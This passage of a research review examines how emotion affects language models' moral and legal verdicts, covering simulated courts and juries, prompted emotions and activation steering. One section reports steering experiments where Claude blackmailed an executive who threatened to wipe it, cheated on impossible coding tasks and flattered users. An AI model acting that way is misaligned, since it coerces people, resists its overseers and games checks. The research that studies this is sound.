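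The evidence that models overlook cues comes mainly from one post. A narrator's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asks for help buying Plan B, an emergency contraceptive that the shop keeps locked up. The narrator makes her do it herself. The top Reddit comment called this cruel because so much was at stake for the sister. Most of the models' responses covered her anxiety and her need for independence but not what the contraceptive implied about her situation. Even so, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B gave the same verdict as the comment and criticised the narrator's lack of empathy.

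Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post because it was short and drew five different verdicts, and they warn that so much disagreement is not typical. They call for more work on whether models miss emotional context in other stories.

Their larger analysis also bears on emotion, but less directly than its labels suggest. They trained classifiers to detect six moral themes in the explanations for each verdict. "Feelings" appeared least often of the six in the models' explanations, and more often in those of Reddit users. The themes come from *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025), which uses "Feelings" for dilemmas about whether someone's emotion is appropriate, such as an overreaction or a secret resentment. A model's explanation could therefore give a lot of weight to a sister's fear without invoking this theme.

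When models did invoke this theme, their verdicts differed more than for any other theme. Claude Haiku cleared the narrator nearly 30% less often, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Reddit users also did so less often. This is a correlation, and a post in which the narrator overreacts would lead readers both to invoke the theme and to blame the narrator. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with models being generally insensitive to emotion.

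The two sets of results don't conflict. In the Plan B post, a reader has to infer fear and urgency from a fact about a purchase. In Saim and Jiang's stories, the sentence opens with the emotion, and the prompt draws attention to it. A model could easily miss the first kind of cue and give too much weight to the second. The studies also used different generations of models, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen's newest was GPT-4 or Claude Haiku. The human benchmark was a forum's most popular comment in one study and four annotators in the other.

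An experiment could compare both kinds of cue using three versions of the Plan B post. The first would leave the sister's fear implicit, the second would state that she was terrified, and the third would replace the contraceptive with shampoo. A model that missed implied emotion would change its verdict when her fear was stated but not when the purchase changed. People who had understood the situation from the start should change theirs only when the purchase changed.

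## Sympathetic defendants and emotional statements in simulated courts

When a narrator expresses remorse about an everyday act, readers can reasonably disagree about whether the remorse is evidence. Courts have firmer rules about what may affect a verdict. If both sides agree on the facts and dispute only what a statute means, the defendant's remorse should not affect the verdict. An experiment built on such a dispute can therefore make the defendant more sympathetic without adding a legal reason to decide the case differently.

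### One appeal, two generals

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered appeal from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, the top general of a neighbouring country, had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia that he knew was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes. On appeal, both sides accepted that he had not aimed his help at any particular crime. The judges had to decide whether the law requires such "specific direction". If it does, he should go free.

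Each judge read about one of two defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, later chaired the United Serbia Party and had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Each judge also received one of two precedents, one favouring the defence and the other the prosecution. Both were weak, because a judge could dismiss their statements on specific direction as passing remarks or point to factual differences between the cases.

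Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* lists every decision. Counting them gives these rates of affirming the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent favours defence | Precedent favours prosecution | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both defendants | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

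The choice of defendant made a difference of 45 percentage points, while the choice of precedent made one of 3 points, in the wrong direction. Law professors Spamann surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

Each cell contains few judges, and some entries are doubtful. Three judges recorded a reversal but wrote reasons for affirming, so they apparently entered the wrong decision. Correcting these entries raises the affirmance rates to 53% for Horvat and 93% for Vuković, and a gap of that size would still arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Another judge was listed as reversing but wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment, which is similar to counting a model's refusal as a "no".

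The two generals also differ in several ways, so the result can't show whether the judges responded to remorse, politics or nationality. Some may have been prejudiced against Serbs without feeling any sympathy for Horvat. The judges' written reasons give little help, because Spamann and Klöhn report that they discussed the precedent, the law and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. One judge came closest to an exception by affirming Horvat's conviction "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

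*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges in the war-crimes appeal with 91 students at elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and showed no clear response to the defendant. Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. A model that ignores sympathy therefore differs from the judges in the war-crimes appeal but may resemble judges in more ordinary cases.

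### GPT-4o decides the appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same appeal that judges and students had received, with the same two defendants and two precedents. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. According to Mousicos (2025), in *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*, GPT-4o followed the precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. The judges' decisions agreed with the precedent in 16 of 32 cases, the number expected by chance.

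The tribunal had decided a very similar case, and GPT-4o may have memorized the outcome. But memory of one outcome can't explain why the model's decisions changed with the precedent.

A stronger objection is that sympathy could affect a model that follows precedent this closely without changing many of its verdicts. Suppose that sympathy for Horvat raises the log-odds of reversing his conviction by 0.5. A judge who would otherwise reverse half the time would then reverse 62% of the time, while a model that would otherwise reverse 97% of the time would reverse 98% of the time. The effect is the same size in log-odds, but an experimenter would probably detect it only in the judge. An appeal with no precedent on either side would better test whether GPT-4o is indifferent to the defendant.

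Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, told it to consider sympathy, and introduced it to legal realism, the theory that judges respond to social and emotional considerations as well as rules. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" with these prompts, and the October revision reports no success. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

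*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, attributes this resistance to the model's architecture. A few failed prompts on one model can't establish that, because GPT-4o's training is at least as likely a cause and other prompts might have worked. The failed prediction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the law professors had made the same mistake about these judges.

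Posner later offered a better explanation in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He argued that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which leave out many of the real influences on a decision. The judges' written reasons fit this account. A model trained on thousands of similar documents would learn to discuss precedent and policy but not the defendant's character, so it would match what judges write more closely than what they decide.

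### Whether a judge should resist sympathy

On one view of the result, GPT-4o did what judges promise to do. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the people before them. Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court, takes a similar position in a conversation with the law professor Nancy Rapoport in *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025). When the law and evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it." She might then urge a higher court to reconsider the rule.

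The kind of question in this appeal strengthens that view, because "aiding and abetting" has to mean the same thing for both generals. A tribunal that required specific direction for Horvat but not for Vuković would be applying two laws to the same conduct.

Posner and Saran defend the opposite view, that resisting sympathy is a failure of judgment. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule to avoid a morally or socially bad outcome, and that this is a strength even though it looks like a weakness. They also reason that because GPT-4o resembled the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

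That inference is weak, because experienced judges can be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's nationality. The argument about bad outcomes is stronger in general, but it fits this case poorly. Both generals gave the same help with the same knowledge of the crimes, so it is hard to say what bad outcome the judges avoided by freeing Horvat more often than Vuković. One could reply that 27 years in prison, the sentence in both versions, is too harsh for a man who regrets the war and works for reconciliation. A court could address that by shortening the sentence, without changing what counts as a crime.

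GPT-4o's reliance on precedent is harder to defend than its indifference to sympathy. Of the 14 judges who received the precedent favouring the defence, seven discussed it and declined to follow it. Some of them explained that its remark about specific direction was not binding, which is ordinary legal reasoning. A model that follows such a weak precedent almost every time may be giving it too much weight. Posner and Saran's label for GPT-4o, "formalist", covers both this possible fault and the model's indifference to sympathy, which looks like a virtue. A good judge could reject the precedent on legal grounds and still treat the two generals alike.

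Others object that fidelity to rules is only part of judging. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Advocate Magazine, 2026) treats it as one component of fairness that can conflict with others. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills needed to establish facts and can't give reasoned justifications. Neither objection settles the dispute about sympathy, and an appeal on agreed facts can't test how well a model establishes facts.

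### Statements to a simulated jury

Jurors have more room than appeal judges to respond to a defendant, because they decide whom to believe. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested whether a defendant's statement changes the verdicts of models playing jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, each with two alternative defendants from contrasting backgrounds, and a statement of about 15 sentences for each defendant. It also wrote profiles of 12 jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A practising lawyer reviewed the cases and sent 67 back for rewriting.

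Twenty models played every juror in every case, with and without the statement. They chose either "not guilty" or one of the listed charges. An expert had scored the charges for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15, with scores above 5 for felonies. Wu defines the statement effect (SE) as

SE = severity without the statement − severity with the statement.

If a juror convicts on a charge scored 9 without the statement and on one scored 7 with it, the effect is 2. A positive effect means the statement made the verdict more lenient. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although 20 models, 12 jurors and four versions of 500 cases would give 480,000.

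The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Average effect | More lenient | Harsher | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14% | 9% | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.31 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.20 | 6% | 8% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

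Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 are at the two ends of the range. On average, the statement made verdicts more lenient in five models and harsher in fifteen, and the average over all 20 was −0.11. In each model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same.

Wu compares this stability with reports that most human jurors make up their minds early in a trial. The comparison is loose because a model that judges the two versions separately has no earlier verdict to stick to, unlike a juror who has already formed an impression from the evidence when the defendant speaks.

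Some of the changes are probably noise. Wu doesn't report how often a verdict changed when a model judged the same version twice, though setting a low temperature of 0.2 where the software allowed should have limited this. Random changes would make about as many verdicts harsher as more lenient, as in GPT-5.5. The difference between the two columns is therefore a better guide to the statements' effect than the total. It is about 10 points towards leniency in Gemini 3 Flash and 8 towards harshness in Qwen3, so at least these two models seem to respond in opposite ways.

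### Emotion, arguments and admissions

Like vivid descriptions of suffering, the statements add information as well as emotion, because they contain claims about what happened. In one case, a woman stabbed her partner during a fight. She tells the jury that she was terrified, that she is "sorry beyond words", and that he came at her with a bottle. If a juror then acquits her, the claim of self-defence may have mattered more than the fear or the apology. Wu told the lawyer to flag statements that introduced decisive new facts, but even an ordinary excuse gives a juror something to weigh.

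The information in a defendant's statement can also explain harsher verdicts. A Claude Haiku 4.5 juror convicted a defendant in a bribery case, citing "his own admission", but acquitted him when there was no statement. A defendant who apologises may be admitting that he was there and did the act. Wu could have isolated the effect of emotion by also testing an unemotional statement with the same claims and admissions.

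The experiment can partly separate emotion from information. The lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for remorse and for emotional strength, which Wu calls "emotional contagion". Wu estimated how these ratings related to the statement effect in each model. Stronger emotion went with more lenient verdicts in a modest majority of models, most clearly in Gemini 3 Flash, and with harsher verdicts in some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse went with leniency in a sizable minority, including the DeepSeek V4 models, and with harshness in Grok and a few GPT models. In half of the models, remorse had no clear relationship with the verdict.

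These are correlations across different statements. A moving statement may also contain a better defence, so the ratings don't fully separate the effect of emotion from the effect of the defence itself.

Wu also fitted a larger model that lets the factors interact, and concluded that emotion or remorse alone can backfire while the two together usually help. This is plausible, since a tearful speech without regret can look like a performance, but the estimates look unstable. For GPT-4o Mini they range from −7.9 to +8.3 per standard deviation, although the average verdict shifted by only 0.2 points. Large estimates with opposite signs are common when predictors overlap heavily, as emotion, remorse and their product do.

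The most consistent predictor of how jurors responded to the statement was their political match with the defendant. Wu gave each juror a political score from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), gave each defendant a score for which side would sympathise more, and multiplied the two to measure fit. For a defendant at +4, a juror at +3 has a fit of 12 and a juror at −3 has a fit of −12. In a substantial majority of models, jurors with a better fit responded more leniently to the statement.

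The jurors' apparent sympathy for their own kind may reflect the prompt, which told the models that their role's background "may affect your decision" and that they should "especially consider" the defendant's speech. A model that follows such instructions well will produce jurors who favour people like themselves. The instructions may also help explain why these jurors responded to defendants while GPT-4o, in the role of an appeal judge, did not. The smaller GPT-4o Mini kept the same verdict more often than any other model in Wu's experiment.

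### Twelve people on twenty-five cases

Most of Wu's comparison with people relies on earlier studies of juries, which used different cases and statements. An appendix adds a direct comparison in which 12 Americans without legal training judged 25 of the invented cases, first without the statement and then with it.

Their average effect was −0.29. On the same cases, the models ranged from +0.50 (Gemini 3 Flash) to −0.92 (Qwen3) and averaged −0.34. The two averages are close, but that is weak evidence about any single model, as with donations to a named child.

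The human average is uncertain. In roughly 300 pairs of verdicts, the verdict became harsher in about 50 and more lenient in about 40, a difference that could easily be chance. The people also saw the two versions in order and might have repeated their first verdict to be consistent. Even so, they kept it only 70% of the time, less often than 15 of the 20 models.

These 12 people gave more lenient verdicts when statements were more emotional, but harsher ones when statements expressed more remorse. They most often explained the harsher verdicts by saying they had taken remorse as evidence of guilt. Some also found the statements performative. A few models also gave harsher verdicts when defendants expressed remorse, but DeepSeek V4 and Gemini tended to be more lenient. With so few people and cases, the human result mainly shows that remorse can count against a defendant when guilt is still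 in question.

### Victims who seem more virtuous

Sympathy can affect how people see a victim as well as a defendant. Psychologists have found a virtuous victim effect, in which people rate someone's moral character more highly after learning that another person has harmed them. One explanation is that thinking better of the victim motivates people to help the victim and punish the wrongdoer.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for this effect. In a minor case, a student named Lucia lets a classmate use her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. Lucia acts the same way in both versions, so the damage is no evidence about her character. Each model rated her ten times per version on a nine-point scale, and the scores below are averages.

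| Model | iPad returned | iPad broken | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |

People's ratings rose by 0.5 points in the earlier experiment that Liu adapted, so every model matched or exceeded the human effect. DeepSeek's rise may have been the smallest partly because its ratings started close to the top of the scale.

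A second case, about a sexual assault, gave less clear results. Three of the five models gave no usable rating of the victim who had never consented. The two ChatGPT models rated her 0.0 and 0.8 points higher than the same woman in a version with no assault, compared with 1.1 points higher among people. Liu also tested a version in which the woman had at first consented and then wanted to stop. People rated her 0.9 points lower than the victim who had never consented, while the two ChatGPT models gave both women 9 out of 9. Liu takes this as a sign that the models don't penalise earlier consent, but ratings at the top of the scale could hide a difference.

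## Emotions induced in the model by prompts or by changing its activations

In the stories and trials, the emotions belonged to narrators, victims and defendants. Researchers have also tried to induce emotion in the model that gives the verdict. This resembles experiments on incidental emotion, in which a person might smell something foul before judging an unrelated act.

### Two ways to induce an emotion

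The simpler method is to tell the model in a prompt that it is angry, sometimes adding a reason, and then ask for a verdict on an unrelated case. The researcher compares this verdict with the one the model gives without the statement about anger. The weakness is that the model may treat the statement as an instruction to act angry. The prompt also states the feeling outright, whereas in people an incidental feeling tends to have more influence when its source isn't obvious.

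The second method is activation steering, which Sauter and Schirmer used to change a model's response to vivid suffering. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied it to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's activations on the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result for each emotion is a vector, a list of numbers representing what distinguishes that emotion from the others. They also removed from each vector the main patterns of variation found in unemotional text.

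As with vivid suffering, adding a multiple of the vector steers the model towards the emotion, and subtracting one steers it away. In this paper, a strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation vector. The prompt never mentions the emotion, so the model has no instruction to follow.

### Models told that they are angry or afraid

In *EAI*, an early study of induced emotion in ethical decisions, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024) used prompts to tell models such as GPT-4, Claude Opus and LLaMA 2 that they felt anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear. The models then labelled acts from the ETHICS benchmark as wrong or not wrong, and chose between options in MoralChoice dilemmas.

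On ETHICS, GPT-4 changed least, and its accuracy rose slightly. Under negative emotions, two LLaMA 2 models did worse on acceptable acts but much better on wrong ones, because they tended to call everything wrong. Suppose a model correctly judges 80% of acceptable acts and 80% of wrong ones. If anger raises its accuracy to 95% on wrong acts but lowers it to 50% on acceptable ones, its overall accuracy on a balanced test falls to 72.5%. This drop may reflect harsher judgment or a bias towards the word "wrong" rather than a loss of moral competence.

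Mozikov and colleagues measured how often models avoided a direct choice on ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas. Emotional prompts generally made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoid choosing less often and GPT-4o more often. An emotional prompt can therefore change how often a model gives a verdict, as well as which verdict it gives.

In later work, *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* attributed the emotion to the narrator instead of the model, and *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) studied small models acting as agents. The most useful follow-up for moral verdicts compared prompts with activation steering as ways to induce emotion.

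### Disgust, anger and condemnation in Qwen3

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used both prompts and activation changes to induce emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. In their gambling experiments, the model never gambled, whatever the odds, when a prompt told it that it was mildly afraid. Adding a fear vector to its activations also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more when the expected payoff was better.

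The model's written reasoning differed too. When a prompt induced the emotion, the reasoning stayed calm and used the emotion as a premise, along the lines of "I feel afraid, so I should choose the safe option". When a vector induced it, the reasoning sounded emotional. Tak and colleagues call the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking".

In the test of moral condemnation, the model read short descriptions of moral violations and rated how wrong each act was and how much punishment it deserved. It also rated how much harm each act caused. Disgust raised condemnation whether it was induced by prompts or by changing the model's activations. The model still condemned acts more when it rated them as more harmful.

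This result is compatible with different effects of disgust. Suppose the unsteered model rates three acts at 2, 4 and 6 for both harm and condemnation. Disgust might raise condemnation to 3, 5 and 7 and leave the harm ratings alone, so the model condemns the same harm more harshly. Or it might raise both sets of ratings to 3, 5 and 7, so the model rates the acts as more harmful and condemns that harm at the usual rate. Harm and condemnation are perfectly correlated in both cases. Tak and colleagues describe mainly a rise in condemnation, which fits the first account better. Disgust might also make the model give higher numbers on any scale. Asking for a morally neutral rating, such as how unusual the act is, could detect this.

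Tak and colleagues also gave the model civil and criminal cases and asked it to rate blame and punishment. Inducing anger made the model assign more severe punishment, as anger does in people. But the effects of emotion were less stable in written cases like these than in structured choices such as gambles. The moral results also come from only one small model.

Anger is also harder to interpret than disgust in tests of whether emotion alone changes a verdict. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, point out that anger usually responds to an offence, whereas rotting food can cause disgust when no one has done anything wrong. A model told that it is angry before it reads about a defendant may infer that someone deserves blame.

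### How much disgust changes people's verdicts

In people, incidental disgust has little or no effect on moral judgments. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found that disgust made moral judgments slightly harsher (d = 0.11), a shift of about 0.17 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, reduced the estimate to −0.01. They regard 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the experiments had confounds. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* found no direct effect on severity in two samples totalling 1,412 people.

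A later meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), found more support for the disgust effect. It combined 101 studies and found an effect of 0.40 on a measure nearly identical to d. But 40 of those studies measured how easily people are disgusted in general, a personality trait. The 61 studies of temporary disgust gave 0.30. The meta-analysis included only peer-reviewed publications, and it counted political and religious attitudes as well as verdicts on acts. Results also varied widely between studies. In the eight studies where the disgust had no particular target and people judged someone else's conduct, the estimate was −0.03.

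Tak and colleagues treat harsher condemnation under disgust as the human pattern. If the human effect is close to zero, Qwen3 matched a well-known hypothesis about people rather than their actual behavior. That would make sense for a model trained on text, since psychologists and journalists have often written that disgust makes people harsher. Tak and colleagues suggest that an emotional prompt encourages a model to apply everyday theories of how emotions should affect choices. The disgust vector's effect is harder to explain this way because the prompt didn't mention disgust. But the vector may have made the model write more like a disgusted person, and disgusted people often sound harsh in writing.

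### Paying to punish an unfair split

A researcher can also ask the model what it feels about the case without first inducing an emotion. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outraged AI*, using a game in which an observer can pay to punish unfairness. One player divides 30 points with another. The observer has 10 points and can either accept the division or pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Before choosing, the observer rates how pleasant or unpleasant they feel (valence) and how intensely (arousal), each from −100 to 100.

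In the first study, 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated observers played the game. The simulated observers were GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, prompted with different personas. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. Overall, the models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rose sharply when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as the split became more unfair. The cost of punishing generally influenced the models less than it influenced people.

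More unpleasant feelings were associated with more punishment in people and in all four models, but the association was much stronger in some than in others. In a second study, Liu and colleagues left out the question about feelings for some observers to test whether asking it changes the decision. The last column of the table applies their estimates to an invented observer who punishes 30% of the time when not asked about feelings. For each model, the column adds the model's published difference from people to the human estimate.

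| Observer | Correlation of valence with punishment | Variation explained | Punishes when asked about feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 1% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 19% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 38% | 70% |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 53% | 47% |

Liu and colleagues describe the second result as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. The experiment does show that the question raised punishment, but among the models, its effect (last column) was larger where the correlation between reported feelings and choices was weaker. The effect was by far the largest on GPT-3.5, whose reported feelings were almost unrelated to its choices, and smallest on o3-mini, whose reports tracked its choices best. If the question worked by making an emotion-like state influence the decision, one would expect the opposite order.

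A simpler explanation is that the question draws attention to the unfairness. A model that has just written "−80" also has that number in its context when it decides, and accepting the split would look inconsistent with it. In people, the emotion question led to more punishment than a maths question answered on the same kind of grid (d = 0.19), so filling in a grid can't explain the human effect. A more informative control for models would ask them to rate how unfair the split is, without mentioning feelings.

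Liu and colleagues also trained a program to predict punishment decisions and used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to measure the contributions of emotion and cost. In people, cost received 31% of the credit, unfairness 34%, and the two emotion ratings together 35%. Valence alone received 43% in o3-mini and 41% in DeepSeek-R1, while cost received between 11% and 28% across the four models. Emotion and unfairness overlap heavily because the observers reported their feelings after seeing the split, so the division of credit between them is somewhat arbitrary. The lower weight on cost is better supported, because the models' punishment rates also changed less than people's did as the price rose. GPT-3.5 even punished more when the price was higher.

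### Emotional appeals after the first answer

Users can also appeal to emotion after the model has given its verdict. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) challenged each of 40 moral judgments by Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B in three ways, one of which was an emotional appeal. The models reported reversing or modifying their judgment after 77.5% of the emotional appeals.

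Emotional appeals changed 77.5% of the models' judgments, appeals to authority changed 97.5% of the same judgments, and arguments that recast the case in terms of consequences changed 60%. An unemotional challenge can therefore change more judgments than an emotional one. This suggests that much of the effect of emotional appeals comes from the models' readiness to give way to a user who disagrees, rather than from emotion.

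The experiment did not include a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", which would show how many judgments change without any argument. Emotional appeals changed 77.5% of the 40 judgments, but if a bare challenge changed 70%, the emotional content would account for only 7.5 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also chose half of the judgments because the model had relied on one ethical framework throughout its reasoning, which it rarely does. Emotional appeals changed 70% of these 20 judgments and 85% of the other 20, so the rate for ordinary judgments may be somewhat higher than 77.5%, though both groups are small.

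### Emotion representations inside Claude

An emotional prompt or appeal changes the text a model reads, so it can't show whether anything like an emotion inside the model affects the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a state directly. They first checked that their emotion vectors respond to the meaning of a text as well as to its emotion words. In one message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same.

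They then steered with the vectors and measured several kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Effect of steering |
|---|---|
| Preferences between activities | "Blissful" made activities more attractive to the model and "hostile" made them less so |
| Blackmail | 72% of runs when steered towards "desperate", 0% when steered away from it |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Rose from about 5% to about 70% between the strongest settings against and towards "desperate" |
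| Flattering agreement with users | Rose with "happy", "loving" and "calm" |
| Needless harshness | Rose with "desperate", "angry" and "afraid" |

In the blackmail test, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who may wipe it is having an affair. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the result doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering towards "desperate" could also increase cheating without any visible sign of desperation in the text. A calm explanation is therefore poor evidence that no emotion representation influenced the answer.

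None of these outcomes is a verdict on a moral dilemma. The preference test included harmful activities, such as helping someone defraud elderly people, but it measured only which activity the model preferred. The blackmail test comes closest to a moral verdict. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model away from nervousness, it blackmailed more often and its output contained fewer moral reservations. In one run, the output described the blackmail as "ethically justified". This suggests that the vectors can affect moral reasoning, but it doesn't show how they would affect judgments of someone else's conduct.

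The vectors would also be hard to interpret if applied to a dilemma. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and they found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the model's own character. If "terrified" became active during the footbridge case, it might represent the fear of the man on the bridge, the bystander's horror or the tone of the coming answer. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble the effects of human emotion, and stress that these do not imply any subjective experience. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about computations in brains.

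### What a steering vector controls

Even when steering changes a verdict, the concept the vector is named after may not be the cause. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, showed this with one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism. They derived each vector from the difference between a model's activations when it was told to apply the theory and when it was only asked for a decision with reasons. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

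Telling a model in the prompt to reason as a Kantian raised its score for Kantian reasoning and lowered its score for utilitarian reasoning, and telling it to reason as a utilitarian did the opposite. The vectors, however, moved both scores in the same direction, whichever theory they were named after. At the stronger of the two main settings, between a twentieth and a third of the paired vectors produced identical responses.

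The reason lies in how Xu and Sun built the vectors. The instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from the neutral instruction in two ways, because it asks for an ethical theory and it specifies which one. The two vectors can therefore be written as

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d,

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. The separating part accounted for only 5% to 8% of a vector's squared length. The shared part was mostly a general request to apply some theory. This is not a failure of all steering, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared much less, and at sufficient strength each moved responses towards its own tone.

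The same problem could affect emotion vectors. Suppose a model rates an act's wrongness at 4.0 without steering, 4.1 with a random vector, 4.8 with a sadness vector and 4.9 with a disgust vector. The disgust vector raises the rating 0.8 points more than the random vector does, but only 0.1 points more than the sadness vector, so most of its effect may come from negative emotion in general. Researchers therefore need to compare a disgust vector with vectors for other emotions as well as with a random one.

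Tak and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. Anger reduces the help people would give to welfare recipients and sadness increases it, but the anger and sadness vectors both increased the help Qwen3 would give. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger vector may mix anger at a person with moral outrage. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting what all 171 emotions had in common, and their vectors had different effects. But the vectors for closely related emotions, such as disgust and contempt, could still largely overlap. Sauter and Schirmer's direction for vivid suffering may have a similar problem, because it could partly represent rule-breaking.

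Xu and Sun scored the reasoning in each response but did not test whether the vectors changed verdicts. Their result is a reason to demand better controls in studies of emotion steering, but it doesn't show that those studies are wrong.

### Three explanations of a human-like verdict

At least three things could explain why a model accepts pulling the lever but rejects the push. The model may have learned the pattern from human writing, its developers may have trained it to reject direct harm, or the description of the push may activate an emotion representation that influences the answer.

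If models copy human writing, they should show the pattern before instruction tuning, and they should follow what people write about emotion even where experiments find something else. Qwen3's response to disgust fits this prediction, because disgust makes people judge more harshly less reliably than popular psychology suggests. So does the failure of a lesson about the identifiable victim effect, which made models favour the named child more. The simplest version of this explanation is that models memorised answers to famous dilemmas. Copying explains the disagreements between models about the footbridge dilemma less well, since they trained on much of the same text.

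If models' verdicts come from trained norms, instruction tuning should make a model reject personal harms more often. The model's strictness should also depend more on whether developers worry about a kind of act, such as torture, than on whether people find it upsetting. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet fit this second prediction. Both judged torture and organ-taking much more harshly than people did, and Claude was more permissive than people about the ventilator. The instruction-tuning comparison with Llama 3 does little to test the first prediction because it measured donations, and the gap in dollars barely changed. Trained norms also can't easily explain why vivid suffering makes models more willing to break a rule against killing.

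If the third explanation is right, suppressing the relevant emotion inside the model should change its verdict, and more for the push than for the lever. The work on Claude makes this plausible by showing that the model has emotion representations that can alter its behaviour. The result closest to a moral verdict comes from Qwen3, where adding a disgust vector can make the model harsher. But a model could respond to added disgust without relying on disgust in ordinary cases. To show that it does rely on disgust, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the verdict changes.

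One experiment could test all three explanations. Researchers would write new dilemmas that differ only in personal force and give them to the same model before and after instruction tuning. They would then steer the tuned model away from fear or disgust.

| Explanation | Gap before tuning | Effect of tuning on the gap | Effect of suppressing fear or disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns copied from text | Present | Little change | Little change |
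| Trained norms | Small or absent | Widens | Little change |
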